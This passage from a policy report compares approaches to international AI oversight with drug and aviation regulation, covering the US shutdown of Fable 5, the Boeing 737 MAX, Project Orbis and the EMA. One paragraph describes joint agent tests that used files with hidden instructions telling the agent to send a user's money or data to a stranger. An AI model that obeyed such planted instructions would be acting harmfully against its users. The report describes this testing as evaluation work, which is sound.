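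The legal basis for the order was also weak. Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence users in a few countries, including China and Russia, but applied the restriction to all foreigners. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on the idea that a company exports a model by answering a foreign user's questions, since the user never receives the weights or the code. Several departments usually review an export licence, but the government skipped that step. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler told Congress that this kind of letter didn't require such a review. At the same hearing, he said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools" at its disposal if they didn't follow the voluntary process.

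The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that also dislikes FDA-style approval, calls this a licensing system in disguise. It argues that the informal system is in some ways worse than a formal one, because the government has published no standards and companies have no clear way to appeal. OpenAI's experience fits that description. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers in late June because the government had asked it to. When Lutnick announced that his department had approved Fable 5, he said the work would help "strengthen America's leadership in AI". Other countries don't share that goal, and some are trying to build competitors.

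### Evidence that others can check

Countries that relied on the United States could see very little of its government's evidence. The executive order's benchmarks are classified. Lutnick's letter didn't describe the danger, and Anthropic says it had received only verbal evidence when it shut the models down. After the Commerce Department lifted the controls, Axios found it unclear which changes had satisfied officials.

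Most of the public technical detail came from Anthropic, including the statement that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. A foreign regulator that wanted to know why Fable 5 was too dangerous on 12 June but acceptable on 30 June would have had to rely mostly on the company's account. The FDA, by contrast, has to publish its reasons for approving new drugs.

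Some secrecy is unavoidable, but the United States already shares intelligence with close allies, so it could share test results with some of them. Countries outside those alliances would be much harder to include, and many of them most need an outside assessment.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had legal powers, decades of experience and an excellent reputation when other countries accepted its certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. The country where a plane is designed normally certifies it. Other regulators then validate the certificate, usually by examining selected features instead of repeating the whole review. The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepted it the same month.

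The plane had new software, called MCAS, that pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a faulty sensor could set it off repeatedly. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual with the FAA's agreement.

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA told pilots how to respond if the nose kept dropping, but let the plane stay in service while Boeing worked on a fix. That December, an internal FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The public didn't learn of the estimate until a year later. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing 157 people and bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

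China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, the day after the Ethiopian Airlines crash. The EU, the UK, Singapore and Australia did so on 12 March, while the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still said it had no basis for grounding the plane. The FAA grounded it on 13 March, a few hours after Canada did.

Boeing employees had done much of the work of certifying the plane, under powers the FAA had delegated to the company. In October 2019, an international panel that included experts from nine other aviation authorities concluded that the FAA hadn't known enough about how MCAS worked. In a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency about the system. Regulators that had accepted the FAA's certificate had therefore also relied on what Boeing had told the FAA.

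EASA insisted on approving the design changes itself, extended its review beyond MCAS to the rest of the flight controls, and ran its own flight tests. The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. EASA followed in January 2021, with some conditions of its own, and Chinese airlines didn't resume passenger flights with the plane until January 2023.

Foreign regulators continued to rely on the FAA, but more selectively. EASA still works under the same agreement with the United States, but its head said it would review more of the safety-critical features of American planes itself. It has examined the flight controls of Boeing's next large airliner, the 777X, more closely. In December 2020 the US Congress tightened the FAA's supervision of company employees who do certification work and required manufacturers to disclose more about systems such as MCAS.

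Even a capable regulator with full legal powers can know less than its partners assume, especially if it depends on the manufacturer for expertise. A frontier AI regulator would depend on developers at least as much. The Boeing 737 MAX groundings also show that a country can use a right to refuse without having its own testing laboratory. Many of the governments that banned the plane could never have certified an airliner, but they could see that two new planes had crashed in less than five months and that nobody had explained why.

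EASA could do much more than that because it regularly certifies Airbus planes and so had its own engineers and test pilots. A country that gives up testing AI models altogether couldn't do the same. Grounding was also a more complete remedy than banning an AI model would be. Once a country had grounded the MAX, none could fly in its airspace, whereas a country that bans a model can still be attacked by people using it abroad.

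### An American arbiter or none

The Council on Foreign Relations article warns that governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo will be reluctant to let an American body funded by AI companies set international standards. It compares such a body to the credit rating agencies, which were paid by the companies whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

Industry money alone doesn't make a regulator untrustworthy, since drug companies' fees pay for much of the FDA's work. It matters more who sets the standards and who can dismiss the examiners. FINRA's rules require public members to outnumber industry members on its board, but the article notes that some public members may develop conflicts of interest. It proposes letting AI companies pay for shared testing equipment, but not for the work of deciding what counts as safe.

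Foreign governments would still have no seat on the board. The allies the article names are in a position to object because they have their own testers or laws. After the June shutdown, President Macron of France warned that his country wouldn't buy models that someone in Washington could switch off overnight.

Most countries have less choice. A health ministry with nobody to evaluate a model can use an American assessment, believe the developer's own claims, or do without an assessment. An American assessment with known biases is better than either of the other two, but the lack of alternatives doesn't justify accepting the American decision automatically. A small country can use American findings about what a model can do, compare them with British ones where they exist, and still decide for itself whether its hospitals should use the model.

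### Safer terms

A government that wants to rely on the United States should try to agree the terms before it needs them. The most important term is access to full test reports, under confidentiality rules if necessary, because a summary that a model "passed" is of little use. The reports should list the version tested, the safeguards switched on, the tests the model failed and any disagreement among the testers. If the US government won't share its classified benchmarks, a relying country should at least ask for the results of tests it can rerun.

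A country that relies on the United States should also ask to send staff to work at CAISI or its successor. These staff would learn how to test models and would notice if political appointees overruled the specialists. Allies could offer useful help in return, such as testers who speak languages that few American evaluators know. The United States could reasonably limit the number of visitors, because people with access to unreleased models are a security risk.

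A relying country should keep the legal right to refuse a model that the United States has approved, and enough expertise to know when to refuse. Amodei's June essay proposes a coalition of democracies with compatible safety rules, in which each country keeps full authority over its own affairs. That would preserve the right to refuse, but it wouldn't help with an order like the one in June, which stopped other countries from using a model they wanted to keep using.

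Allies would also need a promise from the US government. It could agree to give them notice and reasons before cutting off their access, except in a real emergency, and to consider exemptions for hospitals and network defenders. An American law that required published reasons and a judge's approval would protect allies better, since a later president could easily ignore a promise. Anthropic's draft bill would require the Commerce Department to go to court before suspending a model. If that rule had been in force and had also covered export controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick couldn't have acted by letter alone.

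### Models outside American control

Even a perfect American regulator would cover only some of the models that people use. It could require approval for models sold in the United States and supervise American developers closely, but it couldn't inspect a laboratory in Beijing or Shanghai. Axios reported in June that Chinese developers were getting closer to building a competitor to Mythos, and were still publishing the weights of models that rivalled Claude Opus 4.8, another leading Anthropic model. People in a relying country can download those models whatever the American regulator decides.

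American testers can still evaluate a Chinese model once its weights are public, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's models in 2025. A country that relies on the United States could use the results to warn its hospitals and banks. But the evaluation would come after release, too late to stop the model from spreading. Other governments might also suspect that American officials would be harsher on a Chinese competitor than on an American company, which would give them even more reason to ask for the full report.

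The availability of Chinese models also limits how strict the United States can be on its own. If it delays an American model for six months while a similar Chinese one is free to download, users abroad may switch, and the delay would then protect very few people. Amodei proposes slowing Chinese developers by restricting their access to advanced chips and data centres and by protecting American weights from theft. These measures might preserve an American lead for a while, but they can't remove a model that people have already downloaded. Countries that depend on Chinese models would have to get their safety evidence from China, test the models themselves or share the testing with others.

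## Joint standards and reviews with national decisions

Countries can also share part of the approval work while each makes its own decision. They may agree on standards, so that a developer runs one set of tests for all of them, or they may review a system jointly. Unlike a country that relies on a finished report from the FDA or the EMA, a country in a joint review can start work before a foreign regulator has decided, and its experts can ask for another test during the review.

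### One application format for many regulators

Drug companies used to repeat tests because regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States had different technical requirements. In 1990 those regulators and the drug industry associations from the same places founded what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes common guidelines. Experts from regulators and companies draft each guideline. Each regulator then consults on the draft at home and adopts the final version under its own rules.

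Many of the guidelines deal with small but expensive details. For drugs that people take for long periods, American reviewers used to expect 12-month safety studies in dogs or other non-rodents, while Europe accepted six months. A 1998 guideline set the standard at nine months, although Europe could still accept six. Another guideline from that year lets a regulator ask for a "bridging study", usually a small extra trial, if it has reason to think its population may respond differently to a drug.

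The ICH also created the Common Technical Document, a standard layout for applications. It has modules for summaries, manufacturing quality, laboratory and animal studies, and human trials, and each country adds its own module for local paperwork, so a company can send much the same file to every regulator that uses the format. But the ICH doesn't review drugs or tell regulators which ones to approve. The FDA and the EMA had followed its standards for years when they disagreed about whether to approve aducanumab.

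An equivalent for AI would have developers state which version of a model they tested, with which tools and safeguards, how many times they ran each test and what they counted as a failure. Governments would also have to agree on which models it covered, and they are still some way from agreement. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost all of the twenty governments address the same subjects in similar terms, but their rules differ in nearly everything else. Seventeen define the models they cover, but only the European Union and South Korea base the definition on a property of the model itself and add a numerical threshold.

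### Reviewing the same drug together

In 2019 the FDA's cancer centre started Project Orbis, in which several regulators review the same cancer drug at the same time. The FDA's partners have included regulators from Australia, Brazil, Canada, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and the UK. Ideally, the drug's maker applies to them within 30 days of applying to the FDA. The regulators discuss the evidence in joint meetings, and the partners can read the FDA's comments during its review. Each regulator then decides under its own law. If the maker applies abroad much later, a partner may receive only the FDA's finished review, which makes the arrangement closer to reliance on the FDA.

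In the first year, the FDA and its partners received 60 applications covering 16 projects, and they granted 38 approvals. The FDA reports that companies applied to the partners a median of 0.6 months after applying to the FDA, and that the median approval took 4.4 months at the partners and 4.2 months at the FDA. Much of the benefit to patients outside the United States probably came from the early applications, since companies often apply later in smaller markets. The program concentrates on promising cancer treatments, so the figures don't show that the partners could review every drug this quickly.

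The partners can reach different decisions on the same evidence. In 2020 the FDA approved the breast cancer drug tucatinib for patients who had already received at least one similar treatment for cancer that had spread. Switzerland, which reviewed the drug through Project Orbis, required at least two earlier treatments.

The Access Consortium has no leading regulator. Its members are Australia, Canada, Singapore, Switzerland and the UK, which together have about 150 million people, so a joint application may be worthwhile for a company that would otherwise delay applying to each country. The company sends the same file to at least two members, which divide up the review. One might review the manufacturing data, another the animal studies and a third the human trials, while the others comment. Each country then makes its own decision. Australia and Canada completed the first shared review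 of a new drug, apalutamide for prostate cancer, in 2018.

Dividing the review of an application among regulators saves labour more reliably than it saves time, because everyone has to wait for the slowest team. Member countries can still reach different decisions. The UK approved the Alzheimer's drug Leqembi in 2024, while Australia refused it in March 2025 before approving it later that year.

Project Orbis would be hard to copy for AI, because no leading regulator reviews every AI product. The Access Consortium's method needs only a few competent testers who trust each other. One could test a model's hacking skills while another tested its knowledge of biology, which would also reduce the number of places with access to an unreleased model. The testers would have to work faster than the drug regulators, because at the pace Epoch AI measured, nearly three new models would take the lead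 in 4.4 months.

### The network of AI institutes

Government testers already have a forum where they could develop such a system. On 21 November 2024, ten institutes and government offices met in San Francisco to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They came from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. In its mission statement, the network planned to work on research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Members would share results from their own evaluations "as appropriate", so each could withhold them.

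The network changed its name after a meeting in San Diego in 2025. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK coordinates it, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name fits its work fairly well, since it develops testing methods and doesn't approve or ban models. It still has the same ten members, which don't include China, whose permits come closest to approval.

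The network has run three joint testing exercises. American, British and Singaporean testers led the first, in 2024. They tested one of Meta's Llama models on its general knowledge, its performance in several languages, and whether it made up facts when answering from a supplied text. Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025).

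The third exercise tested agents, and the nine members other than the United States took part. It had two parts, one on fraud and leaks of private information and the other on hacking (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*).

For the first part, Singapore tested two models on simulated tasks in English and eight other languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Some tasks were plainly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others looked innocent but involved a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger. In a third kind, the agent might have to post messages from a file, one of which contained a password that a careless agent could overlook. Two other AI models graded the agents' behaviour, and people from the participating institutes checked the grades in the languages they knew. This division of labour was quite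 close to the Access Consortium's.

The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the hacking tests on two open-source models. They used two benchmarks, one with 40 professional-level tasks and an easier one with 79, and ran each task ten times.

### How far the results varied

The three institutes first ran the hacking tests with the same settings to make sure their set-ups were consistent, and then each changed different settings. The exercise therefore shows how much the settings matter, but gives much less evidence of how far institutes would disagree if each designed its own test. Singapore and South Korea came closer to measuring that in 2026, when each built its own environment for testing whether agents leak data.

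The choice of benchmark affected the models' success rates most. Changing the instructions or removing individual tools made no significant difference. Raising the "temperature", which makes a model's output more random, significantly reduced one model's success rate but not the other's. One model used up its text allowance in about 81% of its failed attempts at the harder benchmark, but doubling the allowance barely helped.

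Even with the settings unchanged, the same model often succeeded at a task on one attempt and failed on another. On the easier benchmark, this happened on 45 of the 79 tasks for one model and 39 for the other. A regulator that tried each task once could easily conclude that a model couldn't do something another regulator had seen it do. Estimates of the average success rate became more certain over the first five attempts, but not much more certain between five and ten.

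These results support the idea that governments can share assessments if they first agree on the tests and the number of attempts. But the institutes could all run open-source models without a developer's help. To run an unreleased frontier model, they would need its developer to give several governments equal access, possibly with the model's safeguards switched off.

The network finished its first joint guidance on best practice in 2026. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable, get the best performance from a model and keep records. It is meant for outside evaluators and doesn't oblige any government to act on a result.

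In AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members agree that evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, but leave open what information to share with each other. Canada's institute has argued for as much openness as possible, except about sensitive material such as tests involving biological weapons or new ways to bypass safeguards. A partner government would need that material to check the most serious findings, so a joint review would require a secure way to exchange it.

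### Certifying countries instead of models

Governments could also agree on common standards for regulating AI and let an international body check that each country meets them. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) calls this "jurisdictional certification". It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries' regulatory systems, while national regulators would continue to license developers and their models.

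Aviation works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards, and the FAA investigates whether other countries meet them. If a country doesn't, the FAA can ban its airlines from operating in the United States. The incentive to adopt the AI standards would likewise come from trade:

1. The organisation sets minimum standards, for example that developers need a licence for any model above a computing threshold.
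2. It checks whether a country has put the standards into law and can enforce them.
3. Certified countries refuse to import products that use AI from uncertified ones.
4. They may also refuse to export chips and other inputs to those countries.
5. In the strictest version, a country has to write these restrictions into its own law to be certified.

The fifth step is there because governments often avoid punishing a country that breaks an agreement, since each would prefer another to bear the burden. If the restrictions are already in law, they apply unless governments agree to change them. Trager and colleagues cite research finding that treaties with trade provisions are much more likely to have their intended effects.

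Certification also lets developers deal mainly with their own regulator, so they are less likely to reveal commercial or dangerous secrets to foreigners. A poorer country that couldn't monitor companies itself could ask the organisation to do it.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) ties certification more closely to advanced chips. He proposes an agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would set standards, monitor companies and data centres, and eventually carry out its own inspections. Only countries with a certified regulatory system could import the most advanced chips. Governments would first give each chip a unique number and register it, then track its movements and conduct random audits.

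Chips are a good point of control because few companies make them. Belfield notes that many steps in the supply chain have only one to three suppliers, compared with between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each kind of controlled nuclear equipment. But his plan assumes that frontier models will keep needing enormous computing power. He acknowledges that the case would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, removed that need.

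### A host country that refuses certification

Suppose a medium-sized country has a promising AI developer, imports all its advanced chips and refuses certification. The developer can keep using the chips it already has, so the refusal has little effect at first. Within a few years, it falls behind competitors with newer hardware. It also loses its customers in certified countries and might move its headquarters to one of them. The government would probably accept certification before then, as long as the main chip suppliers and several large markets had joined.

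The plan is much less likely to work if the country is the United States. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, so other governments can't threaten to withhold them. They could ban American AI from their markets, but then their own hospitals and businesses would lose it. Other countries control parts of the supply chain. Factories in Taiwan make most of the best chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines those factories need. But using that control against the United States would risk a trade war with an ally. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that a new measure to restrict China's access to chips is already meeting opposition in the Netherlands.

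The threat of losing access to the best chips has less force against China, because the United States already restricts its access to them. Certified countries could refuse to buy Chinese AI services, but they would struggle to keep out published model weights. Trager and colleagues recognise that software is harder to control at a border than physical goods.

They also warn that if a key country left, others could follow, and the strict version of the agreement might then weaken or collapse. One remedy would be to attract powerful countries with permanent seats or more votes. Smaller countries would then have less say over the standards they had to meet to buy chips.

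The United States can also set conditions on chips without an international body. In 2025 it repealed a rule that had divided countries into three tiers according to the chips they could receive (Shamir and Khullar, 2025, *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*). A government that can make and cancel such a rule by itself may see little reason to let an international organisation decide who qualifies.

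### The Manchester Compact

The UK's current plan is less demanding than certification. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when their leaders meet in the city on 27 and 28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists its four principles:

- People should stay in control of AI systems and be able to find problems and intervene.
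- Developers should be open about risks and report incidents.
- Independent experts should be able to assess how well companies manage those risks.
- AI should benefit the public, including through science and medicine.

Burnham compares the plan to the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small working groups agreed on principles for each country to put into practice (ABC Color, *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"*, 2026). The compact would therefore leave decisions with national governments. The third principle allows for outside assessment but includes no power to block a model that does badly.

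The details would come from technical standards, which the UK's AI Security Institute was expected to propose before the G20 summit near Miami in December 2026. The Cyprus Mail reports that the governor of the Bank of England has called for more international cooperation on testing new models. On 4 December, Burnham still planned to outline his ideas at the summit.

The United States, as host, had already drafted a different agreement, the non-binding Carolina Principles. G20 ministers unanimously endorsed them in September, and they go to the leaders for adoption at the same summit. They ask governments to avoid creating new regulators for AI and to consider what would be lost by delaying new products, according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. The two plans could coexist, because an existing regulator could apply the British standards.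 MeriTalk's *G20 Members Back Light-Touch Approach to AI Regulation* quotes the principles as recommending existing rules for each sector "where appropriate", with new regulation for whatever those rules can't cover, though a government could also cite that text to justify doing nothing.

Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of a Politico analysis, says agreement is unlikely to come easily, citing American reservations, China's ambitions, disagreements within the British government and a very tight timetable. Burnham has said the world can't wait until November 2027 to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

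The UK's dependence on Washington could be a further difficulty. mitk.am's *Թրամփի պատճառով Բերնհեմի՝ արհեստական բանականության (ԱԲ) ոլորտին առնչվող ծրագրերն արդեն իսկ խաթարվել* (2026), an Armenian report that doesn't identify its original source, says the White House told OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until American testers had cleared them. It also says British officials worried that formal agreements might alienate the White House. If the first claim is right, the United States could delay a joint review by delaying its partners' access to new models. The UK also did not join the Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier AI, although Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) says it could still take a leading role among countries other than the United States and China.

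### When one country approves anyway

Governments that share evidence can still approve models that their partners would refuse. Ten governments could read the same report that a model helps amateurs carry out serious cyberattacks, and one could still let the developer publish the weights because it wanted the investment. The other nine would understand the danger better than if they had worked separately, but they would be just as exposed to it.

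Joint work should make this less common when the cause is an honest mistake, but it does little when a government knows the risk and accepts it. Regulators that share evidence reach the same verdict more often, as in the earlier example of ten regulators.

A government may also be embarrassed to approve a model against its partners' published advice. The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after many other regulators had, which is encouraging. But they were all responding to crashes that everyone could see. A test report on an unreleased model would put much less pressure on a government, especially if most of the report were secret.

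Partners could agree that none of them will approve a model until all have seen the results and had, say, two weeks to object. Objecting countries wouldn't have a veto, but a government that went ahead despite an objection would have to answer it in writing. The waiting period would give hospitals and power companies in the other countries time to prepare, and an objection might persuade the developer to fix the problem.

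Certification could go further by requiring every national regulator to refuse a model if tests produced any of a few specified results, such as clear evidence that it could help a novice make a biological weapon. A country that approved such a model would lose its certificate and, with it, access to chips and markets. National regulators would still decide other cases, where governments have better reasons to disagree. But the rule would work only if the countries that host the leading developers accepted it, and they would be giving up part of the decision that this arrangement was supposed to leave to them.

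## How the European Medicines Agency reaches one decision for many countries

For many new medicines, EU countries no longer decide individually whether to grant approval. The EMA runs the review, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, grants a single approval that covers all 27 member states plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. A national regulator can't withhold approval because it would have judged the evidence differently. Governments took thirty years to accept this arrangement and tried several weaker ones first.

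### Why voluntary recognition failed

After thalidomide, the six countries then in the European Economic Community agreed that, from 1965, each must check a medicine's quality, safety and effectiveness before allowing its sale. The Commission hoped that countries with similar rules would come to accept each other's approvals.

In 1975 the European Community created a procedure that let a company with approval for a medicine in one country ask other countries to accept it. The company had to ask at least five, and a committee of national experts discussed any objections and gave non-binding opinions. Röttger-Wirtz reports in *Mutual Recognition and the Ever-incomplete Internal Market for Pharmaceuticals* that companies made only 41 applications in eight years. A reform in 1983 lowered the minimum to two countries, but at least one of them still objected in every case.

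The countries had the same written rules, but reviewers still had to judge whether a trial was convincing or a side effect tolerable. *Learning and interest accommodation in policy and institutional change* (Feick, 2005) attributes the refusals to this discretion. National medical traditions and the interests of local drug companies could influence how reviewers used it.

A new procedure, introduced in 1987 and compulsory for biotechnology drugs, worked better. National regulators had to wait for the committee's opinion before deciding. They could still ignore it, but they followed it more often than before. *Towards a European FDA?* (Broscheid and Feick, 2005) gives two reasons. Biotechnology was new, so national regulators had no earlier decisions to defend. They also heard the committee's view before taking a position, whereas under the older procedure one country decided first and the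 others were then asked to agree. Even so, many national regulators repeated the assessment themselves.

In 1993 governments finally agreed to approve some drugs through a single central decision. The founding regulation called for "a single scientific evaluation of the highest possible standard". Drug companies had pushed for central approval more than patients' groups had. National regulators would lose the final say but would still carry out the assessments, and Broscheid and Feick doubt that the law could have passed without that role. The agency opened in London in 1995 and moved to Amsterdam in 2019 because of Brexit.

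### From application to decision

Companies must use the central procedure for biotechnology drugs, gene and cell therapies, drugs for rare diseases, and new active substances for certain conditions, including cancer, diabetes, HIV and Alzheimer's disease. They may use it for most other new substances. In 2024 the EMA recommended 114 medicines for approval, 46 of which contained a new active substance.

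The Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use (CHMP) carries out the review. Each member state nominates one member, usually from its own regulator, and the committee can add up to five specialists. Two members, called the rapporteur and co-rapporteur, lead the assessment. Teams at their national agencies do most of the detailed work, and the other committee members comment on it.

| Day | What happens |
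|---|---|
| 1 | The review starts, once EMA staff have checked that the application is complete |
| 80 | The lead assessors send their first findings to the rest of the committee |
| 120 | The committee sends the company its questions, and the clock stops until the company replies |
| 180 | If problems remain, the committee can stop the clock again and invite the company to explain itself in person |
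| 210 | The committee must have adopted its opinion |
| Up to 67 days later | The European Commission takes the binding decision |

The committee tries to reach consensus. If it can't, it needs a majority of all its members, and those who disagree can publish their reasons with the assessment. It adopted 123 positive opinions between 1995 and 1999, 107 of them by consensus.

The 210 days don't include the pauses while the company answers questions. It normally gets three months to answer the first set and can ask for longer. When the Commission proposed reforming the system in 2023, it put the average time from application to approval at about 400 days, close to the 409-day median for 2014 to 2016 mentioned earlier. The EMA also has a faster, 150-day track for drugs of major public health interest.

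After the opinion, the Commission drafts a decision and puts it to a standing committee of government representatives. On paper, then, politicians make the decision on the advice of scientists. This arrangement is partly a legal necessity, because the EU's top court has limited how much decision-making power EU institutions can give to agencies that the treaties don't mention.

In practice, the scientists' opinion nearly always decides the outcome. *Supranational regulatory agencies between independence and control* (Gehring and Krapohl, 2007) gives two reasons. Companies apply directly to the EMA, so every later step starts from its opinion. The opinion also comes from experts at the national agencies, which makes it awkward for a government to claim that foreigners have ignored its concerns. Broscheid and Feick reported in 2005 that every final decision until then had followed the Commission's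 draft.

### What the 2026 reform changes

The EU published a large reform of its medicines law on 3 December 2026 (EMA, 2026). The Spanish health news site Infosalus reports in *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica* that the reform enters into force on 23 December, but that most of it will apply only from December 2028. The CHMP will then have 180 days instead of 210 to assess an application. The EMA will also cut its scientific committees for human medicines from five to two, the CHMP and a committee on drug safety, and give patients and health professionals more seats.

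The law also sets a deadline for the Commission's decision, according to an article on the legal site Mondaq. The Commission had proposed cutting its own stage from 67 days to 46. But if reviews now average about 400 days, taking 30 days off the committee's time would shorten them by less than a tenth. Reviews will still include the time spent waiting for companies' answers, so incomplete applications may continue to affect the length of a review more than the legal limit does.

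### Lecanemab

The Alzheimer's drug lecanemab, which its makers Eisai and Biogen sell as Leqembi, went through nearly every stage of the EU approval process where disagreement is possible. Eisai applied in January 2023. On 25 July 2024 the CHMP recommended refusal, and Eisai had 15 days to ask for a re-examination (Practical Neurology, *The CHMP Issues a Negative Opinion for the Approval of Leqembi*, 2024).

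The main trial had scored patients' thinking and daily functioning from 0 to 18, with higher scores being worse. After 18 months, scores had risen by 1.21 points in patients on the drug and by 1.66 in those on a placebo, according to EMA (2024). The committee had to weigh this real but small difference of 0.45 points against the risk of swelling and bleeding in the brain. Most cases caused no symptoms, but some were serious, and the risk was highest in people with two copies of the ApoE4 gene variant.

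In a re-examination, the committee appoints new lead assessors but considers only the data it already has. Eisai therefore couldn't offer another trial, and proposed excluding patients with two copies of ApoE4. On 14 November 2024 the committee recommended approval for people with one copy or none, judging that the benefits outweighed the risks in that group. It also asked for a controlled access programme, regular brain scans and further safety monitoring. The committee decided by majority vote, according to a letter in which Alzheimer Europe (2025), a federation of patients' associations, complained to the Commission about the delay.

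In January 2025 the Commission asked the committee to consider new safety information. The committee reaffirmed its opinion, this time by consensus, for reasons covered in BioSpace's *Biogen, Eisai Continue Leqembi’s European Rally as CHMP Reaffirms Positive Opinion*. But when the governments' standing committee met on 21 March, it couldn't reach a qualified majority in favour, which takes 55% of member states representing at least 65% of the EU's population. An appeal committee also failed to reach one on 7 April. Under the rules, the decision then returned to the Commission, as Alzheimer Europe's *After Appeal Committee “no opinion” on lecanemab* (2025) explains, and the Commission approved the drug for the whole EU on 15 April.

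The process took 27 months. Almost nine of those came after the first refusal, when a second review produced a narrower and probably safer approval than Eisai had originally requested. Governments that had not supported the drug still had to accept the result. They could have blocked it only with a qualified majority against it, and no single country had a veto at any point.

Member states kept a great deal of influence over whether patients would get lecanemab. Eisai started selling it in Austria in August 2025 and in Germany in September, while patients in other member states had to wait for price negotiations.

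### What stays national

EU law leaves drug prices and insurance coverage entirely to member states, and Article 1 of *Regulation (EC) No 726/2004 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2004) explicitly protects those powers. A government can decline to pay for a drug that it thinks offers too little for its cost, and if the drug is expensive, few patients will then use it. This makes the shared decision much easier to accept, because governments only have to agree that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks for the patients who take it. They can still disagree about whether the drug is worth its price.

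Most of the expertise is national as well. The EMA has around 900 staff, a small fraction of the FDA's, although the FDA also regulates food and much else. The EMA can be this small because it draws on thousands of experts at national agencies, which divide the work so that they don't repeat each other's.

A clinical trial needs permission from each country where it takes place. Since 2022 a company has been able to apply to several countries through one EU website, and one of those countries leads the scientific review. But each country still does its own review of matters such as consent and the suitability of hospitals, and it can reject the lead country's conclusion in limited circumstances.

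In an emergency, a country can also let people use a medicine that the EU hasn't approved. The UK did this on 2 December 2020 with Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid vaccine, while EU medicines law still applied there. The EMA recommended the same vaccine on 21 December, and the Commission approved it that day. Hungary used the exception for Russia's Sputnik V vaccine, which never received EU approval. This permission is temporary and applies only in the country that grants it, so one country can take a risk without imposing it on the others.

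### The two routes that still rely on recognition

Most medicines on sale in Europe didn't go through the central procedure. These are largely generics (copies of older drugs) and products with familiar ingredients. A company that wants to sell such a drug in only one country applies there. For several countries, there are two procedures. If one country has already approved the drug, the mutual recognition procedure gives the others 90 days to accept its assessment. If no country has approved it, the company uses the decentralised procedure, introduced in 2004, in which one country prepares a draft assessment and the others comment before any of them decides.

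A country can object only because of a "potential serious risk to public health". A coordination group with a representative from each member state then has 60 days to reach agreement. If the group cannot agree, the case goes to the CHMP, and the Commission issues a decision that binds every country involved.

At first this arbitration achieved little. When a country objected, the company withdrew its application there and kept the approvals it had. Consultants who reviewed the system for the Commission in 2000 found that countries were repeating assessments they were supposed to recognise. After the 2004 reform, a company could no longer stop the arbitration by withdrawing.

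Disagreements became rare over the following years, and the share of cases that went to the coordination group fell from 14.5% in 2006 to 1.6% in 2013. Of 10,392 procedures, 377 reached the group. It resolved 272 by consensus and passed 105 to the CHMP, and only 70 ended in refusal or withdrawal. These figures don't show that recognition would have worked for innovative medicines, because a generic is easier to agree on than a new cancer drug. But the countries that had objected in every case in the 1980s now nearly always accepted each other's work. By then they had worked together for thirty years, and regulators knew that an objection could lead to a binding decision against them.

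### When one country raises the alarm

Doctors, patients and companies report suspected side effects to national agencies or directly to an EU database called EudraVigilance. Staff at the EMA and the national agencies search the database for patterns. If they find one, the EMA's drug safety committee, which has a member from every EU country, assesses it and can recommend a new warning, a restriction or withdrawal from the market. For centrally approved drugs, the Commission then makes the change throughout the EU.

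A country that thinks a drug is putting its people in danger can suspend it on its own territory without waiting for an EU decision. It has to tell the Commission and the EMA by the next working day, and the EU then reviews the drug for all member countries.

In March 2021 Denmark suspended AstraZeneca's Covid vaccine after reports of blood clots, and Germany, France, Italy and several other countries followed within days. On 18 March the agency's safety committee concluded that the benefits still outweighed the risks, and on 7 April it added an unusual kind of clot to the list of very rare side effects. Most countries resumed vaccination, but France limited the vaccine to people aged 55 and over, Germany limited it to those aged 60 and over, and Denmark stopped using it altogether. The EU's approval stayed in force throughout, and each country decided how to use the vaccine in light of the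 same assessment.

### Who pays, and who can go to court

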